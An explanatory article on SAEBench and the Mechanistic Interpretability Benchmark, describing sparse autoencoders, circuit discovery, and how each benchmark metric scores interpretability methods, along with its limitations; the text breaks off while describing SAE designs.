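# Shared benchmark suites for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods

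## What the benchmarks compare and why researchers built them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Most current work concerns language models. Researchers have proposed new methods faster than anyone could compare them, so since late 2024 several groups have published shared benchmark suites, which run competing methods on the same models and data and score them by the same rules. The two main ones are SAEBench, which scores an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers a wider range of methods.

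Both suites use transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position, either the residual stream itself or the output of a single component.

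In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues sort most interpretability methods by whether they do featurization, localization or both. Featurization rewrites an activation in terms that a person might understand, and its best-known tools are dictionaries. Localization finds the parts of the network that matter for a given task, and usually produces a circuit.

### Dictionaries

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions need not be exactly perpendicular, a model can represent more concepts than the activation vector has dimensions. This is efficient for the model, but it means that each number mixes contributions from many concepts.

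A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the basic version in three equations:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each latent, which is a learned unit of the SAE. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent can be completely off. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value, then adds the results and a constant vector $b_D$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The set of directions is the dictionary, and its size is the SAE's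 width. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of about 4,000 to 65,000.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss in the third line. One term, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, which the SAE can always lower by using more latents. The other, $\|h\|_1$, is the sum of the latents' values, so it penalises the SAE for activating many of them. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. If it is too low, the SAE describes each activation with too many latents for a person to interpret, and if it is too high, the SAE leaves out information that the model was using. Training also fixes the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the columns to match. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents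 active on a token, which most earlier work kept between 20 and 200.

There are many variations on this recipe. For example, a TopK SAE has no penalty term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a first version of their suite, *SAEBench*, they listed nine recent variants and asked how well these improvements worked.

### Circuits and the experiments behind them

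The natural next word in the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). It is among the most studied tasks in the field, partly because even small models are good at it (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). If the sentence instead reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", the right answer becomes "John". The second sentence is a counterfactual input for the first, which means it differs from the first in a controlled way.

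With enough sentences like these, a researcher can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts a label from an activation. Here the label is which of the two people does the giving. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the activation contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it.

To learn what information a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with an uninformative one, which can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the component was contributing to it. In activation patching, a more targeted version, the researcher runs the model on the sentence in which Mary gives the apple and records what one attention head computes,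 then runs the model on the original sentence with the recorded value in place of the head's own. If the model now leans towards "John", the head must carry something that depends on who gives the apple, because the two sentences differ only in that. Setting the head to zero would have been less informative, since it would also have removed everything else the head carried.

Researchers can run the same experiment on many components at once. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of this graph proposed as the mechanism for a task. A typical method scores every node or edge by importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. To test the circuit, researchers leave it alone and patch everything outside it with values from the counterfactual sentence. If the model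 still prefers "Mary" about as strongly as before, the circuit accounts for the behaviour without the rest of the network.

### The missing answer key

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features or circuits, because the weights come out of training and no engineer decides which direction stands for what. Suppose one SAE has a latent for dogs and another has separate latents for golden retrievers and several other breeds. Without such a list, researchers have no reference for checking which SAE is closer to how the model represents dogs. In the 2024 announcement of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

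Researchers fell back on proxy metrics, scores that they could compute and hoped would track the quality they cared about. For SAEs the standard proxy was the sparsity-fidelity trade-off, or how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. This is a natural choice because it is roughly what training optimises, but an SAE can score well on it while explaining little. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of infinite width could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible score, and explain nothing. Ordinary SAEs have a milder form of this problem. An SAE with a latent for pigs can lower its L0 by keeping its latent for mammals inactive whenever the animal is a pig, which improves its score on the standard proxy.

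A bad proxy does more harm in sparse autoencoder (SAE) research than it would in a field with large effects. Chanin (2026) observes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE research advances through small comparisons, such as a different penalty or a new activation function, and that later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Small gains accumulate if the scores are sound, but unsound scores lead researchers to build on changes that only looked better and to miss real improvements.

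Circuit research had the same problem, and researchers also disagreed about what a circuit should do. Some wanted the part of the network responsible for performing the task well. Others wanted the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for both. A component that pushes the model towards wrong answers belongs in a circuit only on the second view, so two papers could both report high scores for different things. Researchers also usually chose their own models and tasks, so readers could not tell whether a better score came from a better method.

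Incompatible software also made methods harder to compare, and the benchmark suites have not solved this problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, describes methods scattered across separate repositories, one per paper, with incompatible file formats. A researcher who wants to compare two of them on a new task has to write code to connect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists incompatible metrics as a persistent challenge, along with papers that never compare their method against simple alternatives such as random activations or individual neurons.

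### What a shared suite fixes

A shared suite sets, once for everyone, a number of choices that each author would otherwise make separately, but those choices are not neutral. *MIB* (2025) describes a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Its own claim is that the key goal is to locate task mechanisms and specific concepts precisely in a network and to validate them causally. Someone who thought that interpretability exists mainly to help people form good hypotheses about models would have built a different benchmark.

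MIB uses four well-known models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. It scores a method on a task only if the model itself gets at least 75% of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. SAEBench focuses on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. Choices like these affect the results. Karvonen and colleagues found that one type of SAE had a clear advantage on one of their metrics in Gemma but none in Pythia, which they attributed to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts being tested.

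The datasets determine which model behaviours a benchmark tests. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic for MIB because researchers had already studied them at length, and added two multiple-choice question sets to cover less-studied tasks. The training sets range from 110 examples for simple questions about the colours of objects to 34,400 for addition. Many of SAEBench's tests need already labelled concepts, such as the profession described in a biography or the language of a document, and *SAEBench* acknowledges that these cover a small fraction of what a model encodes. A fixed dataset is also of little help to researchers who want to study a task of their own. *CircuitKIT* identifies making well-formed counterfactual pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit research on the same few tasks.

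MIB pairs every example with a fixed counterfactual, and this pairing determines what the circuit explains. The two apple sentences differ only in the giver. A component that represents the store has nearly the same value in both, so patching it changes almost nothing and it will not appear in the circuit. If the original sentence were paired with one about a school instead, patching would identify different components.

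SAEBench has eight metrics, covering such things as reconstruction and how well an SAE keeps separate concepts apart. It has no overall score, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that any weighting of the metrics would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs between them. MIB has two scores for circuits, one for each of the views about what a circuit should do. Both benchmarks also include baselines, which a method must beat for its results to be impressive. MIB's baselines include randomly chosen circuits and, for methods that rewrite activations, the unmodified activation. SAEBench's charts include principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique that finds the directions along which data vary most.

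The suites differ most in how they score a method. For most of its tasks, MIB has a public test set and a private one of equal size. The private IOI set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public test or training data, so fitting a method to particular names doesn't improve its score there. To get a private score, researchers upload their results to Hugging Face and submit a link through MIB's leaderboard, which queues them for evaluation. According to Arad and colleagues, an entry in the circuit track is either nine circuits, the smallest limited to 0.1% of the model's components and the largest to 50%, or one file of importance scores from which the evaluators extract the nine circuits. A method can be entered in this track only if its results can be put in one of these two forms.

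SAEBench has no such restriction. Researchers download the code and run a single script on their own SAE, and the designers required that the evaluations finish within one to two hours. Convenience is a large part of why people use a benchmark, but here it also lets researchers check their scores as often as they like while tuning an SAE. The time limit also rules out slow methods, such as having people examine latents by hand, even though Karvonen and colleagues concede that manual study can yield insights their metrics miss.

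### From single tests to an audit

Before SAEBench, researchers who evaluated SAEs on more than the sparsity-fidelity trade-off generally tested one property at a time. Some had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would be active, but this often failed to distinguish one SAE design from another. Some trained probes for labelled concepts. Others trained SAEs on models that play board games, where the true features are known, but those metrics do not carry over to language. Researchers also built dictionaries by hand for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, but this approach requires new expert knowledge for each task.

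The beta version of SAEBench came out on 11 December 2024 with eight evaluations, more than 200 SAEs to compare, and an invitation to contribute further tests. The full paper followed in March 2025 and MIB in April. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural language models, then used MIB for a public competition, its 2025 *Shared Task*, which invited new methods for finding circuits and for locating variables in activations. Arad and colleagues published the findings in November 2025. Only four teams took part, with ten methods between them, but the best entries improved on MIB's own baselines.

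In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, which replaces the language model with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Researchers can therefore compare the features an SAE finds with the true ones, which are unknown in real models. In May 2026, Chanin, who also co-authored the SAEBench paper, published an audit of SAEBench. Chanin concluded that two of its metrics are too unreliable to use for evaluating SAEs and that most of the others are noisier than the field had assumed.

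## How SAEBench scores a sparse autoencoder

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to meet five requirements. The evaluations had to take no more than one to two hours per SAE, and a single script had to run them all. The metrics had to be diverse, because an SAE can do well on one and badly on another. The framework had to be extensible, with a standard format that let other researchers add tests. The results had to be reproducible, so that comparisons between designs would be fair.

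The suite barely meets the time limit. On an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs, the eight metrics take 110 minutes for an SAE with about 16,000 latents. Preparation takes another two and a half hours, but researchers do it only once and reuse the results for every later SAE. Reproducibility is harder to guarantee. According to the documentation for SAE Bench, the suite's software package, some results change slightly with the batch size, the number of examples the computer processes at once. One metric also depends on GPT-4o mini, a commercial language model that its owner can change or withdraw.

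The SAEBench paper sorts its metrics into four groups. It leaves RAVEL out of that list but treats it as a test of disentanglement when discussing the results.

| Group | Metric | Material | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Web text | 9 |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | General text | 9 |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | 35 labelled classification tasks | 3 |
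| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Words in the model's vocabulary | 26 |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | 45 |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Biology text and exam questions | 10 |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Biographies and product reviews | 6 |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Biographies and product reviews | 2 |

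### Reconstruction

The simplest way to test an SAE is to replace the model's original activation with the SAE's output and see how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

SAEBench computes this loss for the unmodified model ($H_{\text{orig}}$), for the model with each activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction ($H^*$), and for the model with the activation replaced by zeros ($H_0$). The score, called loss recovered, is

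$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.1 and the loss with zeros is 10, the score is (3.1 − 10)/(3.0 − 10) = 6.9/7, or about 0.986. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction did not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it gave the same loss as zeros.

A score of 0.986 can mislead because it sounds almost perfect. If the losses use natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 in loss means that the model's typical probability for the right token has fallen by about 10%. A second SAE that raised the loss by twice as much, to 3.2, would still score 0.971. Scores cluster near 1 because zeroing an activation in the middle of a network ruins the model's predictions, which makes the denominator large.

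The score is also hard to interpret without the L0. The principal component baseline in SAEBench's charts reconstructs activations perfectly, but it uses about as many components per token as the activation has dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). Karvonen and colleagues regard a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for an SAE.

The same evaluation reports how often each latent activates. This shows which latents are dead, meaning they never activate and waste part of the dictionary. It also shows which latents activate on a large share of tokens, and people tend to find those hard to interpret.

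### Interpretability

If a latent stands for something a person could understand, a short description of the latent should be enough to predict where it activates. SAEBench tests this with a language model.

The evaluation randomly samples 1,000 latents, excluding dead ones. For each latent, GPT-4o mini writes a description, such as "names of dog breeds", based on passages in which the latent is active, with the activating tokens marked. Some are the passages where the latent activates most strongly. The rest are sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen, so that the description isn't based only on extreme cases.

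A language model acting as judge then reads the description and predicts which of fourteen passages activate the latent. The passages are unmarked and in random order. Two have very high activations, two come from the weighted draw and ten are random text. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high score means that most of the SAE's latents have descriptions that help the judge predict when they activate. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' judgements of this kind correlated with people's.

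The baseline for this score is well above zero. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right on ten out of fourteen, or 71%. Chanin tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one. It scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE.

Random passages also make the test easy to pass with a description that is too broad. Suppose a latent activates only on text about golden retrievers, and the description is "dogs". Few random passages mention dogs, so the judge will seldom make a mistake. The test also covers only the latents that the SAE has, so an SAE could score well while lacking a latent for a concept the model relies on heavily.

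### Concept detection

k-sparse probing works in the opposite direction. It starts from a concept that people have already labelled and checks whether the SAE has a latent for it. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the languages of European Parliament documents, programming languages on GitHub and the topics of news stories.

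In the task of recognising French, for example, the evaluation runs each text through the model and the SAE, then averages each latent's value over the text's tokens. It keeps the $k$ latents whose mean values differ most between French texts and the others. It then trains a linear probe on those latents alone, using 4,000 texts, and measures the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new ones. Karvonen and colleagues report results for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on 1, where the probe amounts to a threshold on a single latent. High accuracy at $k$ = 1 means that one latent distinguishes French texts from the others well, even though the SAE was trained without the labels.

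For comparison, SAEBench ran the same procedure on the raw numbers in the residual stream. With one number per task, this baseline had an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE did clearly better. The SAEs differed little from each other, so the metric is of limited help in choosing between them. The software package has since added a second version of the test with 113 datasets.

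A good result doesn't prove that the latent stands for the concept. A latent for the word "she" could help to pick out nurses if most of the nurses in the data are women. Chanin also points out that the probe sets its own threshold, so a latent can activate on far too many texts without being penalized, as long as it activates more strongly on the right ones. A more basic objection to requiring $k$ = 1 is that the model itself may spread a concept over several directions. In that case, needing two or three latents for the concept is not a flaw in the SAE.

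The sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on the latents' values, not on the directions that the decoder adds up. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE so that each latent got another latent's direction. This made the SAE's output useless, but its sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857 and its interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

#### Feature absorption

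Feature absorption is a fault in SAEs that occurs when one concept implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified it in *A is for Absorption* while studying how SAEs represent the first letters of words. An SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" can get a better training score by activating only one of them on the word "short", even though both concepts apply.

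To see why, suppose that each concept has a direction of length 1, that the two directions are perpendicular, and that the activation for "short" is their sum. With one latent per concept, both latents take the value 1. L0 on this token is 2, and the sum of the latents' values, which the training penalty uses, is also 2. If the "short" latent's direction is instead halfway between the two, that latent can reproduce the activation by itself with a value of about 1.41. L0 then falls to 1, and the sum used in the penalty falls to 1.41. The "starts with S" latent can stay off because the "short" latent has absorbed its direction.

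Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They built activations from four perpendicular directions, one for each feature, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present, and the latent for the specific feature took on a mixture of both directions.

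The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and is active on most such words. It is inactive on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Latent 1085's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The ablation had little effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction.

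Absorption matters because a person who looked through examples of latent 6510 activating would reasonably conclude that it detects words beginning with S, since those examples don't show the words it misses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and they worry about people using latents to detect things like bias or deception, where an arbitrary gap could be harmful.

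#### Measuring absorption

The original absorption metric relied on ablation, so it only worked in earlier layers. By about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, attention heads have already copied the first-letter information to another token position, so removing it from the word's position has no effect. The metric also counted absorption only when a single latent did the absorbing and the main latent was completely off. SAEBench uses a more flexible version.

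The evaluation first trains 26 linear probes, one per letter, on the model's activations for words in its vocabulary. Each probe's direction $p$ serves as the reference for its letter. The evaluation then uses sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for the letter. There may be several, because a wide SAE sometimes has separate latents for, say, capital L and small l. This is called feature splitting and is fairly harmless, so the evaluation accepts an extra latent as a main latent if adding it raises the sparse probe's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by more than 0.03.

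For each test word that the probe classifies correctly, the evaluation computes how much each latent contributes in the direction $p$. This is $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$, where $a_i$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ is its direction. If the main latents account for less of $p$ than the model's own activation contains, and other latents help to make up the difference, the absorption score for the word is

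$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

where "abs" is the set of absorbing latents. If the main latents contribute nothing, the score is 1. If they contribute 2 units and other latents contribute 3, it is 0.6. Words with no absorption get 0. SAEBench averages over all the correctly classified words and reports 1 minus the result, so that here too a higher number is better.

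The amount of absorption measured depends on the settings. In the beta version, Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing only if its direction had a minimum overlap with the probe's and it supplied at least 40% of the activation's component along $p$. The final version has no such minimums, and any other latent that contributes positively can count. This catches absorption spread over many latents, but it presumably also counts small chance overlaps, since the directions in a large dictionary can't all be perpendicular.

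In the beta results, standard ReLU SAEs seemed to suffer less from absorption than newer designs. After improving the training of these SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that they had the most absorption of all, and concluded that the earlier result probably came from a large number of dead latents. The absorption metric is also limited because it tests only spelling. Spelling is convenient because the right answer is known for every word, but an SAE's results on first letters may not predict how it handles concepts such as pigs and mammals.

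### Disentanglement by editing

An SAE has disentangled two concepts if researchers can change one through its latents without changing the other. The RAVEL task (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses facts to test this. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the task to compare five families of interpretability methods on a Llama model, and SAEBench adapts it to SAEs.

SAEBench tests whether researchers can use the SAE to change a language model's answer for the country Paris is in from France to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 sentence templates on which the model is most accurate, since changing an answer is only informative if the original answer was right.

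The evaluation encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. A mask with one yes-or-no entry per latent determines which latents to transfer. Latents marked yes take their values from Tokyo, and the rest keep their values from Paris. The SAE decodes the mixture into an activation, which the evaluation inserts into the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. The model then completes sentences about Paris.

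Two scores come out of this:

- The cause score measures how often the edited attribute takes the new value, so that the model now gives Japan as the country.
- The isolation score measures how often the other attributes keep their old values, so that the language is still French.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two scores. SAEBench trains a mask for each attribute on 7,000 examples and tests it on 3,000 more. Half of the training examples reward changing the attribute, and the other half reward leaving the other attributes unchanged.

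A score near 0.5 is poor because the score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. With a perfect reconstruction, transferring every latent would turn Paris into Tokyo completely, giving a cause score of about 1 and an isolation score of about 0. Transferring none would give the reverse. Both cases average about 0.5 without any disentanglement. By comparison, a supervised method that learns its own coordinates for the activation, instead of using an SAE's latents, reached 0.87.

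The RAVEL score also depends partly on reconstruction. In other tests that change latents, SAEBench calculates what the SAE's original reconstruction missed and adds it back after the change, so that only the intended change affects the rest of the computation. Karvonen and colleagues left this correction out for RAVEL because it often lowered the scores by about 0.02. An SAE may therefore fail on some sentences just because its reconstruction loses information about Paris, even if its latents separate country from language well.

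#### Unlearning

The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can help remove a whole area of knowledge from a model. It comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which used a technique called clamping. Whenever a chosen latent activates, clamping replaces its value with a fixed negative number, which pushes the model's activation away from the latent's direction. The researchers found a latent in a small Gemma model that responded to biology text, and clamped it while the model answered a question on dangerous biology. For comparison, they clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question. Clamping some of these had no effect, while clamping others removed the knowledge but caused large side effects.

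SAEBench automatically selects which latents to clamp. It counts how often each latent is active on biology text and on Wikipedia articles, discards those that are active too often on Wikipedia, and clamps the 10 or 20 remaining latents that are most active on the biology text. It then measures the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and on four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Accuracy should fall on WMDP-bio but stay the same on the MMLU subjects. Both tests use only questions that the model answered correctly before clamping with the options in every possible order, so its accuracy starts at 100% on both.

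SAEBench tests sixteen combinations of settings, which vary the number of latents, the limit on Wikipedia activity and the strength of the clamp. It keeps those with an MMLU accuracy above 0.99 and takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. An SAE gets a high score if at least one combination removes much of the model's biology knowledge while barely affecting its other knowledge.

The unlearning metric checks for unintended knowledge loss in only four MMLU subjects: American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. An SAE that removed ordinary biology along with the dangerous kind would lose few or no points, although the damage would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use the technique. Taking the best of sixteen combinations also favours lucky settings. The metric needs a model that already knows the material, and Karvonen and colleagues found only one existing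 unlearning test on which Gemma-2-2B did well enough. The choice of layer matters too, since the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 of that model scored close to zero at every width.

### Disentanglement by deletion

Clamping and transferring latents can both succeed even if the SAE has spread a concept over many latents. Suppose ten latents each contribute one unit to a model's representation of gender. A researcher who finds only one of them can clamp it to −9, which cancels the other nine, so by this test the SAE looks as if it had a single latent for gender. If the researcher sets the same latent to zero instead, nine units remain, and a probe can still easily detect gender from them.

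Zero ablation is therefore a stricter test of what Karvonen and colleagues call completeness, where a small group of latents captures the whole of a concept. They also wanted to test isolation, where different concepts use different latents, which is a broader property than the one RAVEL's isolation score measures. To test these properties, SAEBench uses two metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a few months earlier.

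#### Spurious correlation removal

SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these data, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. It then makes mistakes on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The aim is to repair the probe without retraining it, by removing gender from its input.

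To find the latents for gender, the evaluation trains a second probe on gender itself and gives each latent an attribution score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction and $P$ is the gender probe's weight vector, so the first factor is how strongly the latent pushes the probe towards one answer. The second factor is the difference between the latent's average value on texts about one gender and on texts about the other. A latent that is equally active on both gets a score of zero, however well its direction matches the probe.

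The evaluation sets the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero and runs the biased probe on the balanced set. The SCR score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe gets 65% right, the ablation brings it to 80% and the directly trained probe gets 95%, the score is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, because the ablation has closed half of the gap. If the ablated latents also carried information about profession, the accuracy would rise less or even fall, and a fall makes the score negative.

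SAEBench repeats this for four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the product categories, the misleading signal is the reviewer's sentiment. SAEBench varies the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, but the paper focuses on 20, about as many as a person could reasonably inspect.

SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person looks through the latents and deletes those unrelated to the task. In the 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues tried using a language model instead of a person, but its judgements agreed only moderately with their own labels. Filtering the latents this way mattered little for comparing SAEs, since scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench leaves out the filter, which saves money and avoids any biases the language model has.

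The formula can exaggerate small effects. If the biased probe already gets 90% right and the directly trained one gets 95%, a change of one percentage point in accuracy moves the score by 0.2. Ablating a fixed number of latents can also penalize an SAE that splits a concept across many of them. An SAE with separate latents for "she", "her" and dozens of female names may represent gender sensibly, but ablating 20 latents will remove less of it than in an SAE with a few general gender latents.

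#### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide, and few datasets have such labels. TPP works with any dataset that sorts text into classes. SAEBench runs TPP on five professions and, separately, on five product categories.

The evaluation trains a probe for each class, for example one that separates dentists from everyone else. For each class $i$ it picks the latents that push the probe hardest towards that class and sets them to zero. It then tests all the probes again. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before the ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the latents for class $i$, the score is

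$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the average damage to the probe that the ablation targeted, and the second is the average damage to the other probes. (The SAEBench paper reverses the subtractions, which would give good SAEs negative scores, but its explanation shows that higher is better.) If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, dentists contribute 0.28.

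The subtraction in TPP can give two different failures the same score. An SAE scores 0.05 if its ablations lower the target probe's accuracy by 5 points and don't affect the other probes, which means it has separated the classes cleanly but captured little of each. An SAE also scores 0.05 if its ablations lower the target probe's accuracy by 35 points and the others' by 30, which means it has captured a lot but separated almost nothing. Like SCR, TPP assumes that the model represents human categories such as professions as distinct things, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. SCR and TPP are also the two metrics that Chanin, in an audit, judged too unreliable to use.

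### Comparing scores

Many of these scores depend heavily on L0, so comparing designs using a single SAE from each can easily mislead. Automated interpretability often improves when fewer latents are active, whereas loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP improve when more are. TPP does best at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, and Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that SCR, a closely related test, does not. If an SAE with a new design has an L0 of 150 and an older one has an L0 of 40, for example, the new one may score higher on TPP simply because more of its latents are active.

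Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to train several SAEs of each design, with L0 values spread between 20 and 200, and to train baselines in the same way. If the new design scores higher than the baselines across that range, the improvement is unlikely to be a side effect of sparsity or a lucky training run. They trained all of their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, targeting six L0 values from 20 to 640.

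Karvonen and colleagues did not want to combine the eight results into one number, partly because people use SAEs for different things. Someone who wants to read through latents by hand cares most about interpretability, while someone who plans to put the reconstruction back into the model needs fidelity. The metrics also have different scales and different amounts of noise. Sparse probing scores are close together, but the gaps between designs reach 30–40% on SCR and absorption, so those two metrics would largely decide a ranking based on a plain average. No single L0 value is best for every metric either, and they suggest only a range of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

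## Which sparse autoencoders SAEBench favoured

To compare SAE designs fairly, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, keeping the data and training settings the same wherever they could. The SAEs covered seven designs and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and each was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The comparison covers L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Researchers can set L0 directly only in the TopK family of designs, so the other designs matched their L0 targets only approximately.

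At low L0, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed them slightly worse but led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics.

### The seven designs

The ReLU SAE, the basic version, is trained with a penalty on the sum of its latents' values. Suppose one latent has to reproduce a concept whose strength in the activation is $a$. If the latent's value is $h$, the loss is $(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is lowest at $h = a - \lambda/2$, so training leaves the latent weaker than the concept it stands for. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note this shrinkage in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and describe how newer designs choose their active latents differently.

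Three of the designs in SAEBench keep a penalty but change how it works:

- A Gated SAE uses one calculation to choose the active latents and another to estimate their values, so a penalty on the choice need not shrink the values.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it passes through unchanged.
- A P-annealing SAE changes its penalty during training, from the sum of the latents' values towards a count of the active ones.

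TopK SAEs use the same number of active latents on every token, whether the token is simple or complicated. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch. With $k$ = 40 and a batch of 2,048 tokens, the SAE keeps the 81,920 largest activations in the batch, so one token might use 20 latents and another 60. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise the latents active on one token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch.

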